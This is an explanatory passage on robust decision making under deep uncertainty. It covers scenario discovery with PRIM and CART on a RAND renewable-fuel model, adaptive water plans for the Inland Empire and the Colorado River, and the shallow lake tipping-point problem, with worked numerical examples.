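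| Fuel yield, gallons per ton | 80 to 100 | none |
| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 | none |
| Position of the oil supply curve, per barrel | $43 to $53 | none |
| Electricity produced as a by-product, kWh per gallon | 0 to 2 | none |
| Distribution of biomass supply | two published estimates | none |

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which people change their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. At −0.8, a 10 percent price rise cuts fuel use by about 8 percent, and at −0.2 by only about 2 percent. In words, the requirement becomes very expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, further biomass costs a lot, and drivers hardly cut back as prices rise. These conditions raise the cost together because the law requires a fixed share of all fuel to be renewable. If drivers keep buying, refiners must find a quarter of a larger total, and once the cheap biomass runs out,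 they must pay the higher price for the rest.

Such a description helps in redesigning the policy because each condition suggests a possible remedy. Lempert lists several changes that the RAND team considered. Lifting the limit on ethanol from corn would provide another source of fuel when other biomass is scarce. Counting energy efficiency toward the target would reduce the amount of biofuel needed. A safety valve, like the one that rescued the milestone policy in the Wonderland study, would relax the requirement when meeting it became too expensive. Lowering the target would save a great deal of money but give up some of the benefits.

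### Spurious limits

With nine factors and only 89 failures, PRIM may well place a limit on a factor that has nothing to do with failure, just because a few successes happened to lie at one end of its range. Bryant's software has two checks against this.

The first is resampling, in which the software reruns PRIM on random samples of the futures and counts how often PRIM limits each factor. PRIM limited three factors in all ten of EMA Workbench's reruns: the supply of cheap biomass, the price of further biomass and the elasticity of demand. It limited conversion cost in nine reruns, fuel yield and by-product electricity in two each, and the other three factors in none.

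The second check is the quasi-p-value, which estimates the chance that a limit with no real effect would raise density by at least as much as observed. Without the limit on conversion cost, the box contains 95 futures, of which 68, or 71.6 percent, are failures. With the limit, it contains 87 futures, of which 67 are failures. If the limit had selected those 87 at random, about 62 failures would be expected. A binomial calculation, which gives each future a 71.6 percent chance of being a failure, puts the chance of 67 or more at about 16 percent, so the tutorial drops the limit. For each of the other three limits, the chance is below one in 100,000.

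The p-values are called "quasi" because PRIM violates an assumption behind ordinary p-values, that the researcher picked the hypothesis before looking at the data. PRIM picks each limit out of many candidates because it raises density in these particular data, so the quasi-p-value understates the chance that a useless limit will pass the test. The quasi-p-value also shrinks as the ensemble grows, so an analyst who runs enough futures can make almost any real effect in the model significant, however small.

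The two checks gave different results for conversion cost, which remained in nine of ten reruns but failed the other test. In Lempert's slides on the larger ensemble, the RAND team described one group of cases in the fuels market by limits on four factors, including conversion cost. Conversion cost probably does matter a little. Dropping it simplified the description with only a small loss of density, which is reasonable, but the statistics alone did not require it.

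PRIM found no acceptable second box. Removing the first left 787 futures, 21 of them failures, and the best box among these had a density of 35 percent, far below the required 80. (The tutorial calls this figure coverage, but 35.4 percent matches 17 failures among 48 futures and no fraction of the 21 failures.) So roughly a quarter of the failures have no short description. For a policymaker who is sure that the three conditions will not occur, the failure rate falls from 10 percent of futures to about 3 percent.

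### Classification trees as a rival

The main alternative to PRIM is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), a method from 1984. CART splits the data in two at some value of one factor, using the split that best separates failures from successes. It then splits each part in the same way until the remaining parts, each of which is a box, are nearly uniform or too small to split.

Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared PRIM and CART at RAND in 2008. Nobody knows the true shape of the failing region in a real policy model, so they tested the methods on four invented shapes with known boundaries, built from tapered and intersecting barrels in spaces of three and ten dimensions. Each method had advantages, as ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) report in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. CART needs no supervision, but it typically makes so many splits that the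 result is hard to read, and it can miss the larger pattern because it takes the best split available at each step. PRIM has since become the usual choice for scenario discovery.

EMA Workbench's CART analysis of the energy data divides the 882 futures into eight boxes. The best box has 61 percent coverage and 64 percent density. PRIM's box has higher coverage and density but uses three limits instead of two. CART never uses the supply of cheap biomass, which PRIM limits in every rerun.

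But two of CART's boxes together show that the policy can withstand a higher biomass price when drivers are more willing to cut back. In the first box, demand responds very weakly to price (an elasticity between −0.32 and −0.2), and the requirement tends to fail once further biomass costs more than $148 a ton. In the second, demand responds somewhat more (between −0.44 and −0.32), and failures become common only above $171. The real boundary between success and failure therefore seems to slope. CART approximates the slope with two steps, while PRIM's single box has one price limit, $150. CART's two boxes contain 83 percent of all failures at a density of 57 percent.

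### Failures that do not fit in a box

A sloping boundary is the most common difficulty, and a small invented case shows how much harm it does. Let two factors, x and y, each range evenly from 0 to 1, and let a policy fail whenever x + y exceeds 1.5. The failing futures fill a triangle in one corner. An analyst who describes them with a square box in that corner has these options:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
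|---|---|---|
| x and y both above 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| x and y both above 0.67 | 78% | 88% |
| x and y both above 0.75 | 50% | 100% |

This example has no noise and enough runs, so the whole loss comes from using a square box to describe a triangular failure region. The loss grows with the number of factors. If three factors matter and the policy fails when their sum exceeds 2.5, the smallest box that contains every failure has a density of 17 percent, and the largest cube in the corner that contains only failures has a coverage of 22 percent.

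One solution is to rotate the axes. In 2013 Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues proposed PCA-PRIM, which uses principal component analysis to find new axes that are weighted sums of the old ones, then runs PRIM along them. In the triangle example, a suitable axis is the sum x + y, and a single limit on it gives perfect coverage and density. The new limits are harder to interpret, because a legislator can picture a biomass price above $150 a ton but not a weighted sum of that price and the elasticity of demand. The method also uses one rotation for the whole dataset and, according to ter Horst and colleagues, has trouble with categorical data.

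Trees can also make slanted cuts. Ter Horst and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, HHCART(D), against PRIM and ordinary CART on a new set of artificial shapes with tilted and curved boundaries, blurred edges and irrelevant extra factors. HHCART(D) did not outperform the two older methods, even though slanted cuts should have helped under these conditions. Earlier comparisons used shapes and measures chosen for each study, often with a particular algorithm in mind, so some of the improvements reported for other variants may shrink when researchers test those variants in the same way.

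A policy may also fail for several unrelated reasons. PRIM handles this by searching again after each box, and the second box depends on how the software treats the futures in the first. If the software deletes them, the second box can extend over the same region without losing density, so the two descriptions can overlap. EMA Workbench also offers a procedure that Céline Guivarch and colleagues suggested in 2016, which keeps those futures but relabels them as no longer of interest. A second box that extends into the first then loses density.

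Both procedures treat all failures as one kind. If people care about the differences between failures, analysts can use a multi-class tree, which has more than two labels. For the energy requirement, the labels might be "costly for drivers", "costly for taxpayers" and "acceptable", since the RAND team found that the choice between a fuel tax and a subsidy changes who pays. The tree gives the conditions for each label, and they cannot contradict one another because each future ends up in exactly one branch, but there are usually more branches to explain.

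PRIM handles categorical factors poorly because it cuts at the low or high end of a range, and unordered options have no ends. The sdtoolkit manual rules out categorical factors with more than two values. Even a factor with two values is awkward, since the only possible cut removes every future with one of them, perhaps half of the ensemble. A cut that large can raise density more than any thin slice simply because it removes so many futures, and PRIM then no longer proceeds in small steps. The software can correct for this by dividing the gain in density by the share of futures removed.

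Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) proposed a broader remedy in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*. They ran PRIM many times, each time with a random selection of factors, and combined the results, much as a random forest combines many trees. On three published cases, the combined version performed better on new data than ordinary PRIM, handled mixed types of factor better, and was less likely to overfit the sample. The approach is a more thorough form of resampling because the repeated runs help produce the result instead of only checking it afterwards.

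Finally, the timing of failure may matter. The RAND energy model covers only 2025, which Lempert names as a limitation. In a model that runs over decades, a threshold on the final value lumps together a slow decline and a sudden collapse, even if they have different causes and call for different responses. Some analysts therefore first group the output curves by shape, using a clustering algorithm, and then search for the conditions that lead to each group. The results depend on how the analyst measures the similarity of two curves, and others may dispute that choice too.

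### Slow models and their surrogates

RAND's model is small enough to run 882 futures easily, but a model that needs a day per run is too slow for this. Analysts with slow models increasingly train a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the model, on a modest number of real runs, and then explore the surrogate.

In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) tried this on simulations of a hybrid-electric aircraft and of urban segregation, and report that large explorations then took seconds. They also describe problems with the usual practice. Analysts tend to choose the surrogate with the smallest prediction error, but two equally accurate surrogates can attribute the result to different factors. If the original model contains randomness, an analyst may mistake noise for an effect. The usual ways of turning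 categories into numbers can also distort the explanation. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a survey of the field, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) add that a surrogate puts another layer of assumptions between the inputs and the results.

For scenario discovery, the first of these faults is the most serious, because a box is meant to identify the factors responsible. Surrogates also undermine the significance checks. With 100,000 surrogate runs, every quasi-p-value becomes tiny, although all the information comes from the few hundred real runs used for training. A sensible precaution is to reserve some computing time for new runs of the original model, inside the box and just outside it, and to recalculate the density from those runs alone. Analysts can also train two different kinds of surrogate and keep only the limits that appear with both.

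### Density is not a probability

Density depends on the sampled ranges, just as the overall share of failures does, so the final box's density of 72 percent does not mean that the requirement has a 72 percent chance of failing if the three conditions hold.

The triangle example shows how strong the effect can be. The box with both factors above 0.67 has a density of 88 percent and a coverage of 78 percent. If the analyst lets x and y range up to 1.5 instead of 1 and extends the box to match, its density rises to 98 percent and its coverage falls to 60 percent, even though the rule that decides whether the policy fails has not changed.

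The usual reply is that density measures how well a short description fits the failures in the ensemble, and that nobody should read it as a probability. Its purpose is to show people which conditions to debate. Analysts introduce probabilities only afterwards, if at all, as the Wonderland study did.

The reply is right about how people should read the number, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Analysts use coverage and density to choose the box, so the ranges affect the box's limits as well as the percentages. When failure depends on a single factor crossing a threshold, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.7, the limit doesn't change with the range, but it can change when the boundary slopes. CART's two boxes suggest that the critical price of biomass depends on how drivers respond, so the $150 limit is a compromise across the elasticities that RAND happened to sample.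 A different range of elasticities could well have moved it. In 2009 Bryant listed the design of the sample, and its relation to the significance of a scenario, among the questions that still needed theoretical work.

A narrow range can also hide an important factor. RAND varied the position of the oil supply curve by only $10, between $43 and $53 a barrel, and PRIM placed no limit on it in any rerun. In the summer of 2008, around the time RAND published the study, oil sold for well over $100 a barrel. The extra cost of renewable fuel is smaller when the fuel it replaces is expensive, so a range that included such prices might have put oil among the main conditions. The results show only that oil made little difference within that $10 range.

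Analysts can test for this by widening the ranges, running the search again and seeing which limits move. They can also let each party weight the existing futures by its own beliefs. The density of a box then becomes the total weight of the failures inside it divided by the total weight of all the futures inside it. If the model is sound, this estimates the chance that the policy fails in those conditions, given that party's beliefs. Parties with different beliefs can therefore get different estimates from the same runs. But weighting only works for futures already in the ensemble, and no run had oil at $120 a barrel, so it could not represent the beliefs of someone who expected that price.

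## Water supply in the American West: revising a plan until it holds

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency could revise its own plan, whereas RAND's energy team could describe when the renewable requirement would become too expensive but could not change it. The agency treats wastewater and sells imported water wholesale in a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles, and RAND researchers worked with it through four workshops. *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire* (Knopman, Lempert and colleagues, 2008) describes the last workshop, where the researchers showed how changes to the agency's plan might make it less vulnerable. A few years later RAND applied the same method to the Colorado River, where no single agency is in charge.

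### The Inland Empire's plan and its 200 futures

In 2008 the agency served about 800,000 people and might have had to serve 300,000 more by 2025, according to slides by Lempert. Groundwater supplied 56 percent of the region's water, imports 32 percent, and recycled wastewater 1 percent. Under its 2005 plan, the agency would use 75 percent more groundwater and recycle about 70,000 acre-feet a year by 2025, more than six times as much as before. (An acre-foot is about 1.2 million liters.) The planners' standard was a chance of shortage below 7 percent over 25 years, according to the case-study website Uncertain Futures. The planners had not considered climate change.

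RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) explains how the team built its ensemble using WEAP, a program that tracks the water entering, stored in and leaving a region. Colleagues at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined 21 climate models and concluded that by 2030 the region's summers would be 0.1 to 2°C warmer, while winter precipitation could be from 20 percent lower to 10 percent higher. They used these ranges to generate hundreds of possible monthly weather sequences. The RAND team combined these sequences with other uncertain factors, including delays to the recycling and groundwater projects, the effect of climate change on imports, and the share of rain that seeps into the aquifer.

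The team scored each future by the total cost of water up to 2040, in present value (which gives later costs less weight). The total included the cost of shortages, priced as emergency imports at about 2.5 times the current rate. The agency counted its plan as failing in any future where this total was at least 20 percent above the expected cost, which put the limit at $3.75 billion. In one failing future, the total reached $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages.

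The plan failed in nearly 120 of 200 futures. This doesn't mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failure, because the team had kept only the futures in which precipitation declines, and the plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. Leaving out the wet futures also weakened the case against building more. Uncertain Futures describes a wet future with successful recycling in which the 2005 plan already supplies more water than anyone needs. An expanded plan would probably waste more money in such a future, but the 200 futures included none like it.

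Using scenario discovery, Lempert and colleagues found that high costs were likely only when three conditions occurred together: precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of water percolating into the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imports more than the agency expected. This makes sense because each source can partly cover for another. When less rain falls locally, the agency can pump more groundwater or buy more imports, but it runs short if the aquifer is refilling slowly and imports have been cut as well.

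### Changing the plan now or later

The agency could reach its recycling goals sooner, capture more storm water to refill the aquifer, or help customers use less water. It could also expand "dry-year yield," its program with the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California to store surplus water underground for use in droughts. The RAND team tested four static plans, which added some of these measures at once and then never changed, and four adaptive plans, which held some measures back until they were needed.

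| Plan | Added at once | Added later if reserves fall | Failing futures (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 plan, never changed | Nothing | Nothing | Nearly 120 |
| 2005 plan with updates | Nothing | Efficiency, storm water | About 30 |
| Enhanced plan with updates | Faster recycling, more dry-year storage | Efficiency, storm water | 25 |
| 2005 plan with all enhancements | All of the measures | Nothing | Almost none |

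The agency chose the third plan. Most of the improvement came from the updates, which removed about 90 failures without any extra work in the first years. Part of that gain is due to a weak comparison with a plan left unchanged for 35 years, since water agencies generally revise theirs every few years. The early measures removed only about five more failures. However, a count of failures doesn't show how expensive they are, and the early measures may also have lowered costs in futures that already met the limit.

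According to RAND, one of those early measures, dry-year storage, reduces shortages during temporary droughts but does not help when precipitation declines permanently. Permanent decline was one of the three conditions behind the failures. Faster recycling probably accounted for most of the improvement, because it supplies water in both wet and dry years.

### Signposts, triggers and prepared responses

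The plan the agency chose has the parts of a typical adaptive policy. The immediate actions were the faster recycling and the larger storage program. The signpost was the supply reserve, the gap between available water and demand, averaged over five years. The trigger was a preset minimum for that average. If the average fell below it, the prepared response was to capture more storm water and save more water in homes and businesses.

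A prepared response must still be possible when its trigger is reached. In engineering, an option in the strict sense is the right, without the obligation, to take an action later. De Neufville and Smet (2019), in *Engineering Options Analysis*, give the example of a region that buys land for a new airport but waits to see whether it needs one. Keeping an option open usually costs money. An agency that intends to capture storm water in fifteen years may have to buy the land for the basins today, before someone builds houses on it.

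The conditions that scenario discovery identifies are not always good signposts. A 10 percent drop in average precipitation was one of the conditions that together made the Inland Empire's plan fail, but nobody would detect such a drop in time. If rainfall in a typical year differs from the average by 40 percent, an analyst needs about 64 years of records to reduce the error in the measured average to 5 percent, roughly the precision needed to be confident of a 10 percent change. The supply reserve is a more useful signpost. It falls whether the problem is rain, percolation, imports or rising demand, so the agency can respond without first identifying the cause.

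Setting the trigger means trading false alarms against late ones. As an invented example, suppose the reserve averages 40,000 acre-feet, with a standard deviation of 20,000 from year to year. A trigger of 20,000 applied to single years would go off in about 16 percent of ordinary years. The same trigger applied to five-year averages would go off at about 1 percent of checks.

But averages react slowly. If the reserve starts to shrink by 4,000 acre-feet a year, the average at the first five-year check is 28,000, which is too high to trigger action. By the second check, the reserve is gone. A trigger of 30,000 would catch the decline at the first check, but it would also cause false alarms at about 13 percent of checks when nothing has changed.

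In RAND's model, the agency acts whenever its reserve falls below the trigger. A real agency may argue about the data, wait for another year of rain or fail to find the money, so the count of 30 failures for the plan with updates is probably too low. The Wonderland study addressed this by treating the speed at which later generations notice damage as uncertain, and the Inland Empire analysis could have treated the agency's response the same way.

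A single prepared response may also stop being enough. Dutch researchers developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways for such cases and tried the method on a long-term water plan for the Rhine delta. For each action, analysts work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet the goals and which actions could then replace it. They draw the possible sequences on a chart like a subway map, with a line for each action and stations where planners can switch to another.

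In a hypothetical map for the Inland Empire, recycling might be enough until imports had fallen by a fifth, after which the agency could turn to storm water or desalination. Imports might reach that point in 2030 in a fast-drying future or in 2050 in a slow-drying one, but the choice would be the same. The map would also show dead ends, such as an early project that used up the only good site for a later one.

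### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to seven American states and Mexico. The states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation ran a joint study of how the river system would perform over the next fifty years, and RAND joined in January 2012. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* describes RAND's part of the study, which was to find the conditions in which the system could not deliver the required water and to compare portfolios, or sets of measures, that might prevent these shortfalls.

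Lempert (2020) describes an analysis that ran Reclamation's models of the river through more than 24,000 futures, which combined climate projections with different levels of demand and different political responses to a crisis. His map of the system's vulnerabilities, which draws on later RAND work by Evan Bloom, has one axis for the river's average flow over fifty years and another for its flow in the driest eight years, but none for demand or politics.

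Both measures of flow matter because the reservoirs can together hold about four years of average flow. One dry year therefore does little harm, but eight in a row can drain them, and if the long-run average is also low, there is little water to refill them. Reservoir levels are a better signpost than the driest eight years, which people can identify only afterwards. They work as a signpost for much the same reason as the Inland Empire's supply reserve.

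RAND also built a software tool for assembling measures into portfolios that reflected different approaches to the imbalance between supply and demand, then evaluated the portfolios across thousands of futures. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, report that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. Ocean desalination, watershed management and groundwater banking (storing water in aquifers for later) could help in futures that called for more investment. A planner could use these findings to design an adaptive policy, starting the first group of measures now and preparing the second in case more investment is needed.

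The partners did not get that far in the study. Groves and colleagues call the study a technical foundation for future discussions about an adaptive strategy, a more modest result than the Inland Empire's revised plan. A wholesale agency can accept a recommendation at a board meeting, but every portfolio for the Colorado takes water or money from somebody, and the states have to negotiate over who that will be.

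Since then, conditions on the river have moved toward the drier futures in the ensemble. In August 2021 the federal government declared the first official shortage on the lower river, and the rules for sharing shortages that the states had agreed on in 2007 were due to expire in 2026. The dry futures were clearly worth including, but the shortage does not show how well any of the portfolios would have worked.

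### How likely must the bad futures be?

Building everything at once prevented almost all failures in the Inland Empire, but whether that protection is worth the money depends on how likely the bad futures are. RDM analysts leave that likelihood to the end, as the Wonderland team did, and then look for the probability at which the costlier plan becomes the better choice.

The table's figures, in billions of dollars, are invented except for the $1.9 billion. That figure comes from RAND's analysis, and is the cost of shortages in the $5.3 billion future. The adaptive plan costs $0.05 billion for monitoring and preparation. If shortages look likely, late construction adds $0.30 billion, and the remaining shortages cost $0.70 billion.

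| Plan | Extra cost without severe shortages | Extra cost with severe shortages |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plan | 0 | 1.90 |
| Adaptive plan | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Build everything now | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Let p be the probability of severe shortages. Keeping the old plan has an expected cost of 1.90p. Building everything now has an expected cost of 0.25(1 − p) + 0.65p, or 0.25 + 0.40p. The two are equal when 1.50p = 0.25, so if these are the only two plans, building is better when p is above about 17 percent. Two board members who put p at 10 and 30 percent would therefore choose different plans.

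The adaptive plan has an expected cost of 0.05 + p. It is cheaper than keeping the old plan when p is above about 6 percent and cheaper than building everything now when p is below about 33 percent, so the two board members can both vote for it without agreeing on the odds.

With more than two groups of futures, the threshold becomes a line or a region on a chart. For the Colorado, the analysts sorted the futures into four groups by how large a response they required, from "business as usual" through two "adaptive" groups to a "transformative" one. One of Lempert's charts plots the probability of business as usual against that of the transformative group, so people can find the point that matches their own expectations.

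Money may not have been the main obstacle in the Inland Empire. The agency expected many local sources to become cheaper than imported water, so RAND concluded that acting early would reduce the agency's near-term costs as well as its vulnerability. If a plan saves money even in the good futures, managers can justify it financially without estimating how likely the bad ones are. But the model left out other burdens, mainly staff time and the political effort of persuading the community. The team ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out, partly because it had no better cost data. The agency's managers therefore had to decide whether reducing the number of failing futures from 25 to almost none was worth the extra effort, which they could estimate only roughly.

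### Evidence that the method helps people decide

RAND surveyed the people who attended the Inland Empire workshops. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops, partly to help researchers refine the approach. Surveys like these can show what participants thought of the analysis, but not whether it led to a better decision, because all the participants considered the same agency's plan and no comparison group planned in the usual way. Several long meetings about climate change with attentive analysts might have changed people's minds regardless of the method used.

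Lempert and colleagues also report that the analysis helped the agency build consensus for its plan, even among people who were skeptical about climate change. This is again RAND's view of its own work, but it is plausible, because a skeptic doesn't have to believe that rainfall will drop by 10 percent to agree that the plan would perform poorly if it did, or that the agency should monitor its reserves. The agency also cited the results to partner agencies and the public as support for measures already in its 2005 plan.

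*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a controlled experiment published by Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues in 2017, gives better evidence on how people choose. Participants were asked to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. Some used a decision tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others used one that presented it as forecasts. The two groups explored the available policies in similar ways, but participants with scenarios more often picked policies that did well over the full range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

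So the presentation changed the choice. It is harder to say whether the choice improved, because guarding against the worst case makes sense only if that case is likely or severe enough to justify the sacrifice. *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) reports a talk in which Andrew Parker, one of Gong's coauthors, said that a concrete scenario can draw attention to unlikely disasters that decision makers tend to neglect, but can also make them seem likelier than they are. The probability thresholds in RDM partly address this problem, since people use them to weigh the danger against what they would sacrifice to guard against it. The fishery experiment compared two ways of presenting uncertainty but did not test the whole RDM cycle, in which participants would also have drafted new policies.

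Water agencies have continued to use the method. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* includes case studies of the Inland Empire, the Colorado and the Metropolitan Water District, which used RDM to choose triggers for its long-term plan. Metropolitan paid for a further RAND study, completed in early 2020, which tested its 2015 plan against a wider range of conditions. RAND never published this study, but its *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes the work. Metropolitan presumably found the first analysis useful, since it paid for a second, but this is weak evidence that its plans perform well.

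There is hardly any evidence on how well these methods perform. Walker, Marchau and Swanson (2010), in *Addressing Deep Uncertainty Using Adaptive Policies*, wrote that few governments had put adaptive policies into practice, partly because nobody had yet established that they worked better than static ones. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, listed a fuller evaluation of the method's effectiveness as work still to be done.

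Such an evaluation is difficult because each region experiences only one future and follows only one plan. The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Climate Change Action Plan* (2019) reports that the agency serves about 875,000 people. That is only 75,000 more than in 2008, when the agency thought it might have to serve another 300,000 by 2025. Slower growth would have reduced the strain on supplies under any plan, so an ample reserve today would not prove that the revised plan was better.

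Analysts could separate the two effects by running the recorded weather, population and imports through the WEAP model twice, once with the 2005 plan and once with the revised one. The result for the abandoned plan would still depend on the model, but the analysts would no longer have to guess future conditions.

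## The shallow lake: measures of robustness near an irreversible threshold

The shallow lake problem has become a standard test for methods that look for robust policies. It is an invented case based on how real lakes behave. A town gains from every unit of phosphorus it discharges into a shallow lake, but past a certain level algae take over and the lake no longer supports fishing or tourism. A water agency that runs short in a drought can recover when the rain returns, but the town may never get the clean lake back. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published the model in 1999. Ward, Singh and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting tipping points*, use a version of it to test search algorithms because it needs little computing time but is mathematically hard.

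### A lake with two resting levels

The model has one equation, which gives next year's phosphorus level from this year's level, X:

next level = X + a + n + X^q / (1 + X^q) − bX

The town chooses a, its discharge for the year, but does not control n, the natural inflow. The fraction represents recycling, the return of phosphorus from the sediment to the water. Recycling is almost zero in a clean lake, climbs steeply as the phosphorus level rises and then flattens out. The parameter q sets how steep the climb is. The last term is the phosphorus the lake loses each year through outflow, sinking and uptake by plants and animals. All quantities are dimensionless.

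Suppose that q is 2, b is 0.42 and all inflow stops. The level then stays put only where recycling equals removal, that is, where X²/(1 + X²) = bX. One solution is a lake with no phosphorus. Dividing by X and rearranging gives bX² − X + b = 0, so the others are

X = (1 ± √(1 − 4b²)) / 2b

which comes to about 0.54 and 1.84. The lower value is the tipping level. At 0.5 the lake removes 0.21 a year and recycles 0.20, so it slowly clears. At 0.6 it removes 0.25 and recycles 0.26, and the level climbs until it settles at 1.84, although nobody is adding any phosphorus.

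The square root is real only if b is at most 0.5. Below that value, the polluted state persists after discharge stops, so the code in EMA Workbench labels 0.42 "irreversible". When b is between 0.5 and about 0.65, the lake can still jump to a polluted state, but it recovers if the town cuts its discharge far enough below the amount that caused the jump. Above about 0.65, the lake does not jump.

In practice some phosphorus always flows in, and this lowers the tipping level. With a steady total inflow of 0.04 a year, a lake with b = 0.42 tips at about 0.33, so 0.54 is only the last point at which stopping everything would still save it. There is also a largest steady inflow that the lake can take without tipping at all. Both limits depend strongly on b:

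| b | Tipping level with no inflow | Largest steady inflow a clean lake can take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.023 |
| 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.032 |
| 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.046 |
| 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.054 |

With a natural inflow of 0.02 a year, the town can safely discharge about 0.026 a year if b is 0.42, but only 0.003 if b is 0.30. A town that is unsure of b therefore doesn't know its safe discharge to within a factor of eight. Some models of people losing the skills they delegate to AI have a similar tipping point.

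### Searching for policies with several goals at once

Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response*, used a planning horizon of 100 years. The town sets its discharge once every five years, so a policy is a list of 20 numbers fixed in advance. The town's utility in a year is 0.4a − 0.08X², where a is the discharge and X is the lake's pollution level, and each year counts for 2 percent less than the one before. Discharging 0.026 adds about 0.01 to utility each year. A lake at its polluted resting level lowers utility by about 0.27 a year, as much as 26 years of such discharges would add.

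Singh and colleagues searched for the one policy with the highest expected utility, which is the usual approach. They also searched with five goals that different townspeople might hold: high expected utility over the whole century, high utility in the first year, high utility in the second half of the century, low average phosphorus, and a high share of years with phosphorus below a critical level of 0.5, slightly under the exact tipping level.

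When there are several goals, usually no single policy is best, but many can be ruled out because another policy is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Many-objective search looks for the policies that remain. It typically uses an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random policies, recombines and alters them, and keeps those that no other policy rules out. After millions of trials, the remaining policies approximate the full set of worthwhile trade-offs, known as the Pareto front. For the lake, the search kept 399 policies.

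With this approach, people can see how much of one goal they would have to give up to gain more of another before they decide how much each is worth. With a single utility function, somebody has to set those weights first. In 2013, Joseph Kasprzyk, Lempert and colleagues combined this kind of search with RDM and called it many-objective robust decision making. In ordinary RDM, people propose the early policies, as they did in the Wonderland study, but in the many-objective version the algorithm proposes hundreds.

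The result still depends on which goals the analyst chooses and how the analyst measures each one. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a search for rules to operate four reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River for hydropower, farm water and flood protection in Hanoi. In one version, the analysts scored each rule on each goal by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations. They found that even slightly different ways of posing the problem could produce quite different sets of surviving rules.

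How much people gain from seeing the trade-offs is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues used imaginary stakeholders and wrote that they knew of no formal study of how such displays affect their users.

### Ninety thousand futures for the lake

Singh and colleagues treated only the natural inflow as deeply uncertain. They fixed b at 0.42 and q at 2, so the threshold did not vary, despite the title of their article. They used nine probability distributions for the inflow, with averages of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 a year and three degrees of variability, and drew 10,000 futures from each. They designed every policy with one distribution, whose average was 0.02, and used the other eight only to test those policies.

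The policy with the highest expected utility tipped the lake in a third of the 90,000 futures. So did one of the 399 policies, which scored well on the three utility goals. A compromise policy, with middling scores on all the goals, tipped it in only two futures.

The table above helps to explain the failures. A town that expects a natural inflow of 0.02 can add up to 0.026 of its own and stay within the lake's limit of 0.046. If the natural inflow turns out to be 0.03, the total is 0.056 and the lake must eventually tip. Both high-utility policies tipped the lake within 20 years in all 30,000 futures with the highest average inflow, regardless of the variability. The one-third failure rate therefore depends on the researchers' choice of three averages. If they had also tried 0.04 and 0.05, the rate would have been at least 60 percent, and at 0.05 the compromise would have failed too, because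 that inflow tips the lake even if the town adds nothing.

Singh and colleagues also measured robustness as the share of futures in which a policy met three standards at once. Phosphorus had to stay below the critical level in 99 percent of years, its average had to stay under a set limit, and the town had to earn at least half of the highest expected utility. The compromise policy met all three in nearly every future, while the policy chosen for its utility scores did so in about two thirds. Policies close to the compromise on the trade-off chart often did much worse, so a town could not assume that a slightly adjusted compromise would still be safe.

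The policy with the highest expected utility scored zero on this measure even with the inflow it was designed for. It kept phosphorus below the critical level in 98 percent of years, only one percentage point short of the standard. The two bad years were probably the last two, because the model stops after a century and counts no later damage, so discharging heavily at the end increases utility. If that is the cause, the zero is due more to the model's cutoff than to the use of expected utility.

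### Rules that react to the lake

Every policy in that study was a fixed schedule, which the town follows even while phosphorus is visibly building up in the lake. In *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management of deeply uncertain socio-ecological tipping points*, Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017) searched instead for rules that set each year's discharge according to the current state of the lake. This time the characteristics of the lake system were deeply uncertain. The rules gave better and more robust trade-offs than fixed schedules and took far less computation to find.

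An invented rule shows why. The town discharges 0.2 × (0.2 − X) each year, and nothing once X reaches 0.2. With a natural inflow of 0.02 and b = 0.42, the lake settles at about 0.12 and the town discharges 0.016 a year. A fixed schedule of 0.016 has the same result. If b is instead 0.30 and the town doesn't know it, the fixed schedule brings the total inflow to 0.036, well over that lake's limit of 0.023, and the lake tips. Under the rule, phosphorus builds up faster than before, the town cuts back in response without needing to know b, and the lake settles at 0.19 with a discharge of about 0.002. In their review of reservoir operation, Giuliani et al. (2021) describe this use of feedback to compensate for uncertainty.

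Rules are also easier to search for than fixed schedules. A fixed schedule needs a number for each decision, so the search grows with the length of the plan. The invented rule has two numbers however long the plan is.

The rule is a continuous version of the signposts and triggers in the Inland Empire's plan. Like them, it works only if the warning comes in time and the town acts on it. Here the warning comes in time because the level rises gradually toward the tipping point. A lake with b = 0.30 and a natural inflow of 0.03 tips even if the town discharges nothing, so no rule can prevent it.

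### Three measures, three winners

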